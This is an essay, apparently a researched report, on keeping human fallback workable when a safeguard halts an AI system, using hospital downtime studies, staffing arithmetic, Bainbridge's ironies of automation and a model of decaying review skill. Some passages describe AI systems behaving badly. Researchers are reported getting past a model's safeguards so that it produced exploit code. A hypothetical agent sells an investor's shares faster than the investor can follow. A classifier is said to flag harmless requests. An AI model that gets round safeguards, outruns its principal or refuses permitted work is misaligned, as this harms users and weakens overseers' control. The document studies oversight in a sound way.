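# Keeping human fallback workable when a safeguard halts an AI system

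## What a halt hands to people

Human fallback is the people, tools, information and procedures that take over a job when an automated system stops doing it. For example, pilots fly by hand after the autopilot disconnects, and nurses chart on paper while the hospital's computers are down. Many safety plans for artificial intelligence rely on something similar. A halt occurs when a safeguard, such as a software filter, a confidence threshold or a supervisor with a stop button, detects a sign of trouble and stops the AI system from acting. In a pause-and-defer design, the system then passes the decision, or the work, to people.

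So far lawmakers have paid more attention to stopping AI systems than to handing their work over to people. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". As Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, the Act does not define a safe state. A workable meaning is a condition in which the system does no further harm while it is halted. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that health systems now design an AI tool's kill switch before they launch the tool. The work remains after someone uses the switch, so it also matters who will take it over and whether they can do it.

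### One case, or all of them

In a case deferral, the safeguard passes a single case to a person while the system continues with the rest. In a system stop, the whole system halts and all its work has to be done some other way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, illustrates both with a radiology example. A radiologist who spots a wrong reading corrects that one report. A clinical lead who sees a pattern of wrong readings suspends the AI for every patient with the affected condition, and people then have to read all of those scans without it.

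A deferred case usually reaches people as a decision to make, with the file attached, because something about it is hard or risky. When the whole system stops, people get everything, including routine work that nobody has done by hand for months and tasks the system left half finished. Perez notes that stopping a model's output does not recall instructions it has already issued, and that messages sent and orders placed stay as they are. People have to find out what the system did before they can safely continue.

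Events at the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, which Perez recounts, show how differently an automated fallback and a system stop can affect people. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers, programs that screen requests, which diverted those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This was an automated fallback, in which a simpler or weaker automated system takes over and no person has to do anything. The HAX Toolkit, design guidance from Microsoft, lists an older technology or a simpler version of the same model as fallback options, alongside a human. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The warning was 90 minutes, according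 to an Axios headline that Perez cites, and full access did not return until July 1. The order came from outside the product, but it was a system stop for anyone whose work ran on those models.

Clinicians have begun to worry about the same thing. When Swedish-style "standalone" reading of mammograms, with an AI in place of one of the doctors, was

 still at the planning stage, the staff and experts who took part in *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* put an AI shutdown on their list of risks, because it could delay diagnoses.

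### A message service with ten reviewers

Suppose a health system uses AI to answer the messages that patients send through its website. The AI handles 1,200 cases an hour and defers 5% of them, so 60 an hour go to a team of ten reviewers. Each reviewer takes six minutes per case, so the team's fallback capacity, meaning the amount of work it can do per hour to an acceptable standard, is 100 cases an hour. On an ordinary day, the reviewers are busy 60% of the time. Then a safeguard stops the whole system, and all 1,200 cases an hour go to the same ten people.

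| | Case deferral | System stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reaching reviewers each hour | 60 | 1,200 |
| Cases ten reviewers can finish each hour | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewers needed at six minutes a case | 6 | 120 |

The load is twelve times what the team can do, and the queue grows by 1,100 cases an hour. The team would fall behind even at two minutes a case, a pace that may be possible because the AI had been deferring only the awkward cases and most of the rest may be easy. At that pace the team could do 300 an hour, a quarter of what arrives. To keep up, each reviewer would have to finish a case every 30 seconds.

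The service is imaginary but plausible. *Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology* proposes AI triage that would automate routine replies and flag urgent complaints for clinicians. The volume is large, but a big organization could reach it. *Taming the In-Basket* counted 342,990 messages in a year at one group of clinics, or about 170 for each working hour, so 1,200 an hour is roughly the volume of seven such groups. There is also no obvious pool of spare readers. Medical assistants and care coordinators typically read patients' messages first, according to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, and clinics that serve poorer patients are often short of them.

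*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) examines a similar service at a financial firm, where an AI assistant answers customers' first queries and a staffed contact centre serves as the fallback. British financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the longest or largest disruption the firm has declared acceptable. Shelby recommends that the firm set one for running without the assistant and rehearse the switch back to people. Shelby warns that while the assistant is working well, the firm will be tempted to cut the contact centre below the size the fallback needs.

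Some remedies for overload work only while the AI is running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that limit, the operator should slow the system, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers. Slowing the AI reduces deferrals because the AI produces them. After a system stop, messages come straight from patients, who keep writing.

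### Notice, people, skill and information

A fallback with 120 reviewers on the payroll could still fail. It needs enough people, and they must know that a halt has happened, have the skill to do the work unaided, and have the necessary information and tools. Hospitals have run short of each of these, mostly in cases that didn't involve AI.

People don't take over work they believe a machine is still doing. Researchers found four malfunctions in the software that issues alerts to clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the first of them by chance during a demonstration, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected*. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* describes a faulty printer in the US Veterans Affairs health system that failed to print more than 1,000 letters about test results. Shelby describes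 a harder problem, silent degradation, in which a model keeps answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse. Monitoring built to detect outages shows no fault, so the system isn't halted and even an excellent fallback goes unused.

A human fallback needs enough people available when the halt happens. *Management of a Multi-Room Downtime Event in a Multi-System Environment* describes a proton-therapy centre where a fault put treatment rooms out of action one weekend. Managers considered treating some patients on the Sunday to free capacity for the week ahead, but dropped the idea because they could not arrange nurses, therapists, physicians, physicists, front-desk staff and security at the last minute. People also need permission to do the work. In *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal*, a study of cancer nurses, one nurse complained that nurses had to deal with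 every incoming message, including many that they could not address. If ten reviewers are not allowed to answer medication questions, they add no capacity for answering them.

People who are good at their jobs can still lack the skills a fallback requires. After a ransomware attack, surgical residents at a trauma centre who were competent with digital processes had trouble adapting to manual ones. Senior surgeons had to spend extra time and effort teaching them, according to a survey described in *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*. Some of those residents may never have learned the manual process, whereas skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Organizations try to prevent skill decay with drills, which rehearse the fallback and range from a tabletop discussion to working with the system switched off. Good automation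 weakens the incentive to hold these drills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that while an automated checker works, improving it reduces the benefit of extra human skill, which can leave less of that skill in reserve for when the checker fails.

After a halt, people also need information to work with. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found clinicians reconstructing chemotherapy doses from memory after attacks on the platforms that held them. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's referral network that in 2020 lost its connection to the rest of the network after a ransomware attack. Radiologists there wrote orders on paper, viewed images on the scanner's own console and stored them on discs, and staff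 later had to reconcile these records with each patient's chart. *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes one partial remedy, a separate, read-only copy of patients' records that clinicians can open on a phone when the main system is down.

Missing information also reduces capacity. If the message service's reviewers need six minutes per case with a summary and nine without it, losing the summary cuts the team's capacity from 100 cases an hour to about 67.

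Similar lists exist for people who supervise AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI-written software, includes competence, time and information among its conditions for effective review, and measures competence by the share of planted faults that a reviewer catches unaided. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly and are able to act. Those conditions fit case deferral well. But after a system stop, people have to do the task themselves, so the number of people available matters far more than it does for checking a machine's output.

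### Why the evidence comes from hospitals

There is little direct evidence about AI halts. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nothing had stopped the system. Hospitals have long experience with two situations that resemble the two kinds of halt, and researchers have studied both at scale.

Clinical alarms resemble case deferral. A bedside monitor or prescribing program picks out a small share of cases and refers each to a clinician, who decides what to do. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that one teaching hospital's software produced 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions between 2019 and 2021, and that prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Many alerts are non-actionable, meaning that they call for no intervention because they are false or clinically unimportant.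 The share of alerts that are correct is their positive predictive value. If only six of the message service's 60 hourly deferrals were correct, the value would be 10%. An override rate does not measure positive predictive value directly, since a hurried doctor can also dismiss a correct alert.

Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines it as a mental state, but observers can time and count only the response.

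The comparison is imperfect because an alarm adds a task to work a clinician is already doing, while a deferral transfers a task the AI would otherwise have done. If a doctor dismisses a drug alert, the prescription still goes through, but if a reviewer ignores a deferred message, the patient gets no reply and the case stays in the queue, where a manager can see it. Reviewers therefore have more reason to respond than clinicians do, and alarm studies may overstate how many deferred cases they would neglect. A tired reviewer could still neglect cases less visibly, by approving whatever the AI suggested to clear the queue.

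Downtime, when a hospital's computer systems are unavailable, whether planned or not, is closer to a system stop because the whole workload falls on staff at once. It is common enough that *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* calls it inevitable. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruption detected at 759 hospitals during a single software failure in 2024. Straw and colleagues drew on 59 studies, from 13 countries, of cyberattacks alone.

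Those attacks took away much more than an AI system. Depending on the hospital, staff lost patient records, telephones, paging, laboratory systems or monitors. Halting an AI system may leave all of these running, so downtime studies probably overstate the shortage of information. They are also likely to understate the shortage of staff, because nurses who lose their computers are still doing familiar work, though more slowly, on wards staffed for their patients. The message service has ten people for a job that needs 120, as if a hospital had lost eleven-twelfths of its staff along with its computers.

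### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some would stop and hand over by default, because a delay usually does less damage than a wrong action by a machine. Others reply that the human fallback often exists only in documentation. This is close to what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. Some, including Shelby, would require a staffed and tested fallback and give no credit for one that an operator has documented but not resourced. Others would send less work to people. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, adjust the threshold for human review to the length of the queue, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for how tired the reviewer is.

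## The case for stopping and handing over by default

People who would stop by default are extending an old rule from railways and chemical plants, that doubt counts as danger. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required a driver whose train ran over a detonator, a small warning charge clipped to the rail, to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal came, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal. Many process plants use the same logic today. Their shutdown systems push the plant towards a safe state when power or a signal is lost, without anyone having to prove a fault first.

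When an AI system could cause permanent harm, even a fairly small chance of a fault can justify the delay of handing over to a person. A patient who gets a reply an hour late has usually lost very little, but one whom the AI wrongly tells to keep taking a medicine that is causing internal bleeding may die. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent doesn't bring back the shares it has already sold, and unwinding the trades is slow, costly and incomplete.

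Handing a decision to a person also makes someone responsible for it. A patient can ask a nurse to explain a decision, and an employer or a court can hold the nurse to account. Some lawmakers already treat access to a human decision as a right. From January 2027, Colorado will let consumers request human review of certain adverse decisions, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That qualification could weaken the right where few reviewers are available.

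A default also helps because people are reluctant to stop things, and a system that stops itself when in doubt doesn't rely on them to do it. At a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and try again when the approach becomes unstable, yet Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. If trained pilots continue that often, an overseer with a stop button may well do the same.

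### What the rules ask for

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of that part of the EU AI Act, lists what human overseers must be able to do. Under point (d), they can decide in a single case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Point (e), the last on the list, lets them halt the whole system with a stop button.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system, to assign people to oversee it, to keep its logs, and to monitor it against the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Perez points out that the provider writes the instructions, and that the Act gives deployers no independent means of finding the risks. No public authority can order an overseer to press the stop button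 described in Article 14.

Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed much of the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the obligations for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* now lists 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies and procedures for checking compliance.

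American guidance is voluntary. MANAGE 2.4, an item in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system to be "in place and applied". In its 2022 internal standard, Microsoft asks developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long either change would take to reach every user. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 applies the default to the model itself, which must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Each such failure is a small halt that returns the unfinished task to whoever set it.

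Under the AI Act, a backup for the halted work is optional, since developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup plans. Shelby separates rules about whether an AI system is trustworthy from rules about whether a service can continue without it. A firm could satisfy every trustworthiness rule and still have no rehearsed way to carry on when its AI supplier fails. Even the harm that stopping a system could cause rarely comes up. California's S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez wants stronger powers to stop AI, paired with fallbacks that need no AI.

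### How often anything stops a harmful system

Supporters of stopping by default think AI systems currently stop too rarely, and Perez's study of AI incidents is their best evidence. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each code the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers.

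The first step was to exclude the 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. The models then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything had, and whether a stop had been feasible. They agreed on what had stopped it in about 80% of cases but on feasibility in only about 60%. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules fixed in advance and decided the hardest cases personally.

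Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. Of the 241 stops, 209 came from companies, government agencies, courts or infrastructure providers. The other 32 were technical cutoffs inside the system, which are closest to the popular idea of a kill switch.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available and nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority | 506 |
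| A stop was possible, but nobody had built the technology | 126 |

The gap looks different for systems that act on their own, such as robots and driverless cars. Among 35 incidents in which such a system kept running because no stop was in place, the technology to stop it was missing in 30 and the legal authority was missing in five. A new legal power to halt AI would therefore help least with the systems that can do physical damage fastest, unless someone also built the technology to stop them.

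The 80% figure has limits because it comes from a database of things that went wrong, and Perez acknowledges that a stop that quietly averted harm is less likely to appear there. The coding rules also don't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. For example, a Silicon Valley shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one running into a small child in 2016, but the incident still counts as one with no stop.

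A bigger difficulty in applying this evidence to a hospital's AI is that most of the recorded incidents involve information harms such as deepfakes and defamation, and nobody has to take over a deepfake generator's work when it is shut down. The database is also unlikely to include patients harmed after a hospital switched its AI off, because it catalogues harms by AI. A study based on it could therefore show that people stop AI too rarely, but could hardly show that they stop it too often. The 340 cases in which someone could have acted and didn't are stronger evidence of reluctance, although the coders found it hard to tell whether a way to stop the system had gone unused or had never existed.

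Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop, or to be able to stop, and only three of those, in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or withdraw permission to use it. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, but even if those are counted as one, only seven of 28 contain such a requirement. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, but none covers halting one that is already running.

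### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a real and very large system stop. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, and describes Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

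There is little evidence about how those people coped. Delante's *US government suspends access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a marketing agency's news digest and so a weak source, reports that subscribers went straight back to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that developers who had built the new models into their own software faced severe disruption. Anthropic kept its other models running throughout, so most users had an automated fallback.

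It was also an easy test, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and most people who lost it could presumably go back to what they had been doing the week before. A withdrawal after a year, once organizations had rearranged their work and staffing around the model, would be much harder to cope with. Mythos 5 may already have been harder to replace. Its users were a small group of organizations defending software against attack, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Some American organizations got it back after two weeks, but Anthropic does not describe what they did in the meantime.

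Whether the stop was justified depends on what anyone could have known that Friday. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models, including much weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the withdrawal prevented very little. But the government acted before the two weeks of joint review, and supporters of stopping by default would say the policy is meant for this kind of uncertainty. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest, replied that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

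During the pause, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Access returned in stages, the last on July 1. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before, so users face a permanent increase in small halts. Opus 4.8 handles the requests the classifier blocks.

### One hour at the message service

A rough calculation shows when stopping helps. Suppose a safeguard at the imaginary message service reports a possible fault, and experience suggests a 20% chance that the fault is real. In the terms used for alerts, the safeguard's positive predictive value is 20%. A real fault would harm 10% of the 1,200 patients who write in an hour. If the service continues, the expected harm in that hour is

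0.20 × 0.10 × 1,200 = 24 patients.

If the service stops, the ten reviewers answer 100 messages and leave 1,100 waiting. Stopping is clearly better if the delay harms 1% of the patients who wait (11 people), but worse if it harms 3% (33 people). The break-even rate is about 2.2%. A manager would struggle to estimate the actual rate to within a percentage point, especially during an incident.

Fallback capacity changes the result, as the table shows. Continuing costs 24 expected harms in every row.

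| Messages people can answer in the hour | Left waiting | Harms if delay hurts 1% | Harms if delay hurts 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 11 | 33 |
| 300 | 900 | 9 | 27 |
| 400 | 800 | 8 | 24 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If delay hurts 3% of those waiting, stopping breaks even only once people can answer 400 messages an hour, which would take forty reviewers at six minutes a message. With ten reviewers, the safeguard would have to be right more often, and a stop would make sense only above a 27.5% chance of a real fault. If delay hurts 1%, that threshold falls to about 9%. The same warning from the same safeguard could justify a stop at a well-staffed service but not at a thinly staffed one.

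Supporters of stopping can fairly object that the calculation treats every harm as equal. If a wrong answer is on average twice as bad as a late one, continuing does as much harm as 48 late answers, and stopping does less harm in every row. They can also object to the use of an average. Continuing harms 24 patients on average, but four times in five it harms nobody, and one time in five it harms 120 patients in an hour. A health system might reasonably accept 33 smaller harms to avoid that risk.

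Other simplifications in the calculation favour stopping. It assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, even with a queue eleven times longer than they can clear in the hour, and it covers only the first hour. By the end of the second, 2,200 messages are waiting, some for nearly two hours, and the share of patients hurt by the delay has probably risen. Continuing also risks harm in the second hour, but by then engineers may know whether the fault is real. The service therefore has reason to keep a stop short and to decide beforehand what evidence would end it.

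### Choosing a safe state

Supporters of stopping have a good reply to the 33 harms, which is that the service chose a poor way to stop. It left patients in one undivided queue without telling them. In a better safe state, every patient would get an automatic notice that replies are late, with a number to call about urgent symptoms. Patients could mark a message as urgent, and a fixed list of words such as "chest pain" could move other messages to the front.

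Suppose delay would harm 3% of the 1,200 patients who write in an hour. Ten reviewers could easily answer those 36 patients if they knew who they were. If the simple sorting rules pick out 100 messages, including 24 of the 36, the reviewers answer those 100 and delay harms the remaining 12 patients, which is half the expected harm of continuing. About three-quarters of the messages picked are not urgent, but the sorting still makes stopping less harmful than continuing, without adding reviewers.

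Other industries have long planned where and how a system stops. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, Perez explains, the alarm only alerts the driver, who can keep going until the train reaches a platform and people can get off safely. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting power. Stopping on the spot can be the wrong choice, as when a robotaxi stalls in a traffic lane.

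A safe state can also depend on something that the stop turns off. Perez recounts the disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. An engineer parked an oil train on a slope for the night with too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. The message service could make a similar mistake by using its AI to sort the urgent messages. If the safeguard halted that AI, the sorting would stop when it was most needed.

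Even good sorting only delays the problem, because the messages set aside still need answers, and some that were routine in the morning will be urgent by the evening. After eight hours, 8,800 messages are waiting. The ten reviewers would need 88 hours to answer them, even if no more arrived.

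## The case that human fallback often exists only on paper

So far, the ten reviewers at the message service have noticed that the AI stopped and have answered each message correctly in six minutes. Sceptics about human fallback doubt that real reviewers would do as well after a year in which the AI answered nearly everything. They think a plan that names people as the backup often settles who will be responsible without giving any reason to believe those people can do the work.

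### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process industries with some examples from flying, is the classic statement of this argument. It starts with how engineers divide up a job, automating the parts they can specify and leaving the human operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

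Taking over requires practice, and it usually requires more skill than normal operation because something has gone wrong. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. These skills fade without use, and an expert who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may handle it like a beginner. That operator will also struggle to tell whether a swing comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction.

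Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching can't replace that. In 1983 many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that those plants depended on skills that the next generation of operators would never acquire.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what is going on. People who ran plants manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has to act with much less knowledge of what the process is doing.

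Watching the machine is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, asking people to judge those decisions as they happen is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

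The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in. The message service could face this problem. Each of its ten reviewers now handles six awkward messages an hour and gets plenty of practice. If a better model deferred only a tenth as many, the whole team would receive six an hour, or 36 minutes of work in total. Keeping all ten reviewers would leave them with too little practice to stay skilled, while keeping only one would cut fallback capacity to ten cases an hour.

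Bainbridge proposed some remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Operators at one plant apparently wanted more manual work than they were getting, and switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Bainbridge also thought that a plant should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap.

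### Signing off on decisions

Many governments have made human review a condition of using algorithms. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, and the rest were official guidance and material on American risk-scoring tools for criminal justice or child welfare.

Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that human oversight works. When they do cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually do so to express reservations, especially about people relying on the algorithm too much. Green reads the wider research as mostly suggesting that people cannot reliably do any of the kinds of oversight the policies call for. Requiring it anyway can make matters worse, because a faulty algorithm that officials might otherwise have rejected becomes acceptable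 once a person signs off on its decisions.

Doctors have begun to make a similar complaint. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the AI's assessment could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Rejecting it means extra documentation and, if the AI is right, a late cancer diagnosis for which the doctor may be liable. American, European and World Health Organization guidance all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, but the paper calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems.

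In an interview for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a legal and policy expert compared relying on the physician alone to sending every player on a soccer team off the field except the goalkeeper. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop* (2026), a health forum's summary of an article in *The Lancet*, attributes cursory reviews partly to clinicians' lack of time, institutional constraints, and automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion.

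Most of this criticism concerns people who check an AI while it is running, so it fits case deferral better than a system stop. A radiologist who approves an AI's readings without checking them might still read scans well without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* treats checking the AI and working without it as parts of the same job, and counts oversight as meaningful only if the clinician can also "proceed safely when the system is unavailable".

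### Who takes the blame

One possible reason organizations keep relying on weak human fallback is that someone else bears the consequences when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation.

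At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly. They inferred it from another reading, wrongly concluded there was too much water, and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. A presidential commission recognized the plant's systemic problems but concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

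Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift. Lowering the nose would have fixed this, as pilots learn early on. But the two junior pilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, and they had only about four minutes before the crash.

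Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the handover itself goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed, so the rules helped determine who would look responsible. The certificate depends on the pilot taking over, but certifying the autopilot doesn't include checking whether the pilot can. This is close to what sceptics mean by a fallback on paper.

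The operator is not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish's argument is also about how people assign responsibility, not how often handovers fail, and it is most useful here as an account of incentives. A hospital that expects a nurse to take the blame for a bad handover has less reason to pay for the practice that would prevent one.

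### How a careful organization can still lose the skill

Even an organization that pays for all its mistakes might let its human fallback decay. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, models mathematically how this could happen. An automated checker and human reviewers look for errors in the same work, and the model adds their evidence together. Human skill fades unless the organization pays for practice or training. Managers foresee all of this and choose the combination of upkeep and errors that costs least in total.

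The result depends on one condition:

∂²m_w / ∂K ∂G_w > 0

Here m_w is the probability of missing an error while the checker works, K is the amount of human skill, and G_w is how informative the working checker is. More skill always reduces missed errors, but the condition means that the reduction is smaller when the checker is more informative.

Under the model's formulas, one extra unit of skill would help reviewers with very little training catch about ten more errors in every hundred alongside a weak checker, but only about 0.2 more alongside an excellent one. If the checker failed, the same extra skill would help them catch about 16 more. But in the illustration the checker is out of action only a fifth of the time, so the manager of an excellent checker sees little benefit from training and cuts it.

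The table shows what happens to three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each has just had a long period in which the checker worked.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
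| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no training for the task would catch 12.6% of errors, so at the start of an interruption the organization with the best checker does little better than it would with novices. Its choice still makes sense over the long run. Averaged across normal operation and interruptions, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weakest checker, so a manager who looked only at the average would see no problem.

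Shifting the blame for errors means fewer of them are caught when the checker first fails. If an organization with the intermediate checker bears only 30% of the harm from its errors, it catches 23% of them at that point instead of 50%.

All these figures come from a model with invented parameters, and Gan and Gan present them as an illustration. The condition can also fail, because some tools make expert judgment more valuable, and improving such a tool would give managers a reason to train people more. The model covers only the skill of spotting errors. The message service's reviewers would also need to write replies, and that skill might fade more slowly or more quickly.

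### Why a promise to retrain is not a reserve

If an organization accepts the loss of skill and plans to retrain people when it needs them, it has no protection until the retraining takes effect. Retraining is still a better plan than expecting the old abilities to return without effort. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a conceptual paper about what AI systems leave behind when organizations withdraw them, argues that organizations often expect this.

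Gan and Gan show this with simple arithmetic. Suppose reviewers need a skill level of 1 to meet a safety target, they lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to make a difference. If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, and they miss the target in every period but the first. To stay at or above 1 until help arrives, they have to start at

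1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37.

If training took eight periods, they would have to start at about 2.1. The organization can hold a smaller reserve if trainees are already on their way, if doing the work by hand during the interruption restores skill quickly, or if the decisions can safely wait.

Gan and Gan therefore propose that organizations maintain a reserve of skill large enough to meet a stated target. In their illustration, this is affordable. Requiring people to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails raises costs by about 15% for the organization with the best checker, but its total cost is still about a third below that of the organization with the intermediate checker. A stricter target would cost more.

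An easier stopgap is to let reviewers be more suspicious. If they are allowed to wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the least practised team catches 50.6% of errors at the start of an interruption instead of 21.5%. But the team then holds up four times as much sound work, probably when it is already short of time.

### What would settle it

Before a government agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. Sceptics would apply the same standard to a pause-and-defer plan, and wouldn't count the human fallback as a safeguard until someone had shown that it works.

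Green and Bainbridge also think that some systems should not go ahead. Green would rule out algorithms that violate fundamental rights or are untrustworthy, even with a person overseeing them. Bainbridge reached a similar view about machinery that can fail within seconds, too fast for anyone to take over. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and engineers should not build it if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

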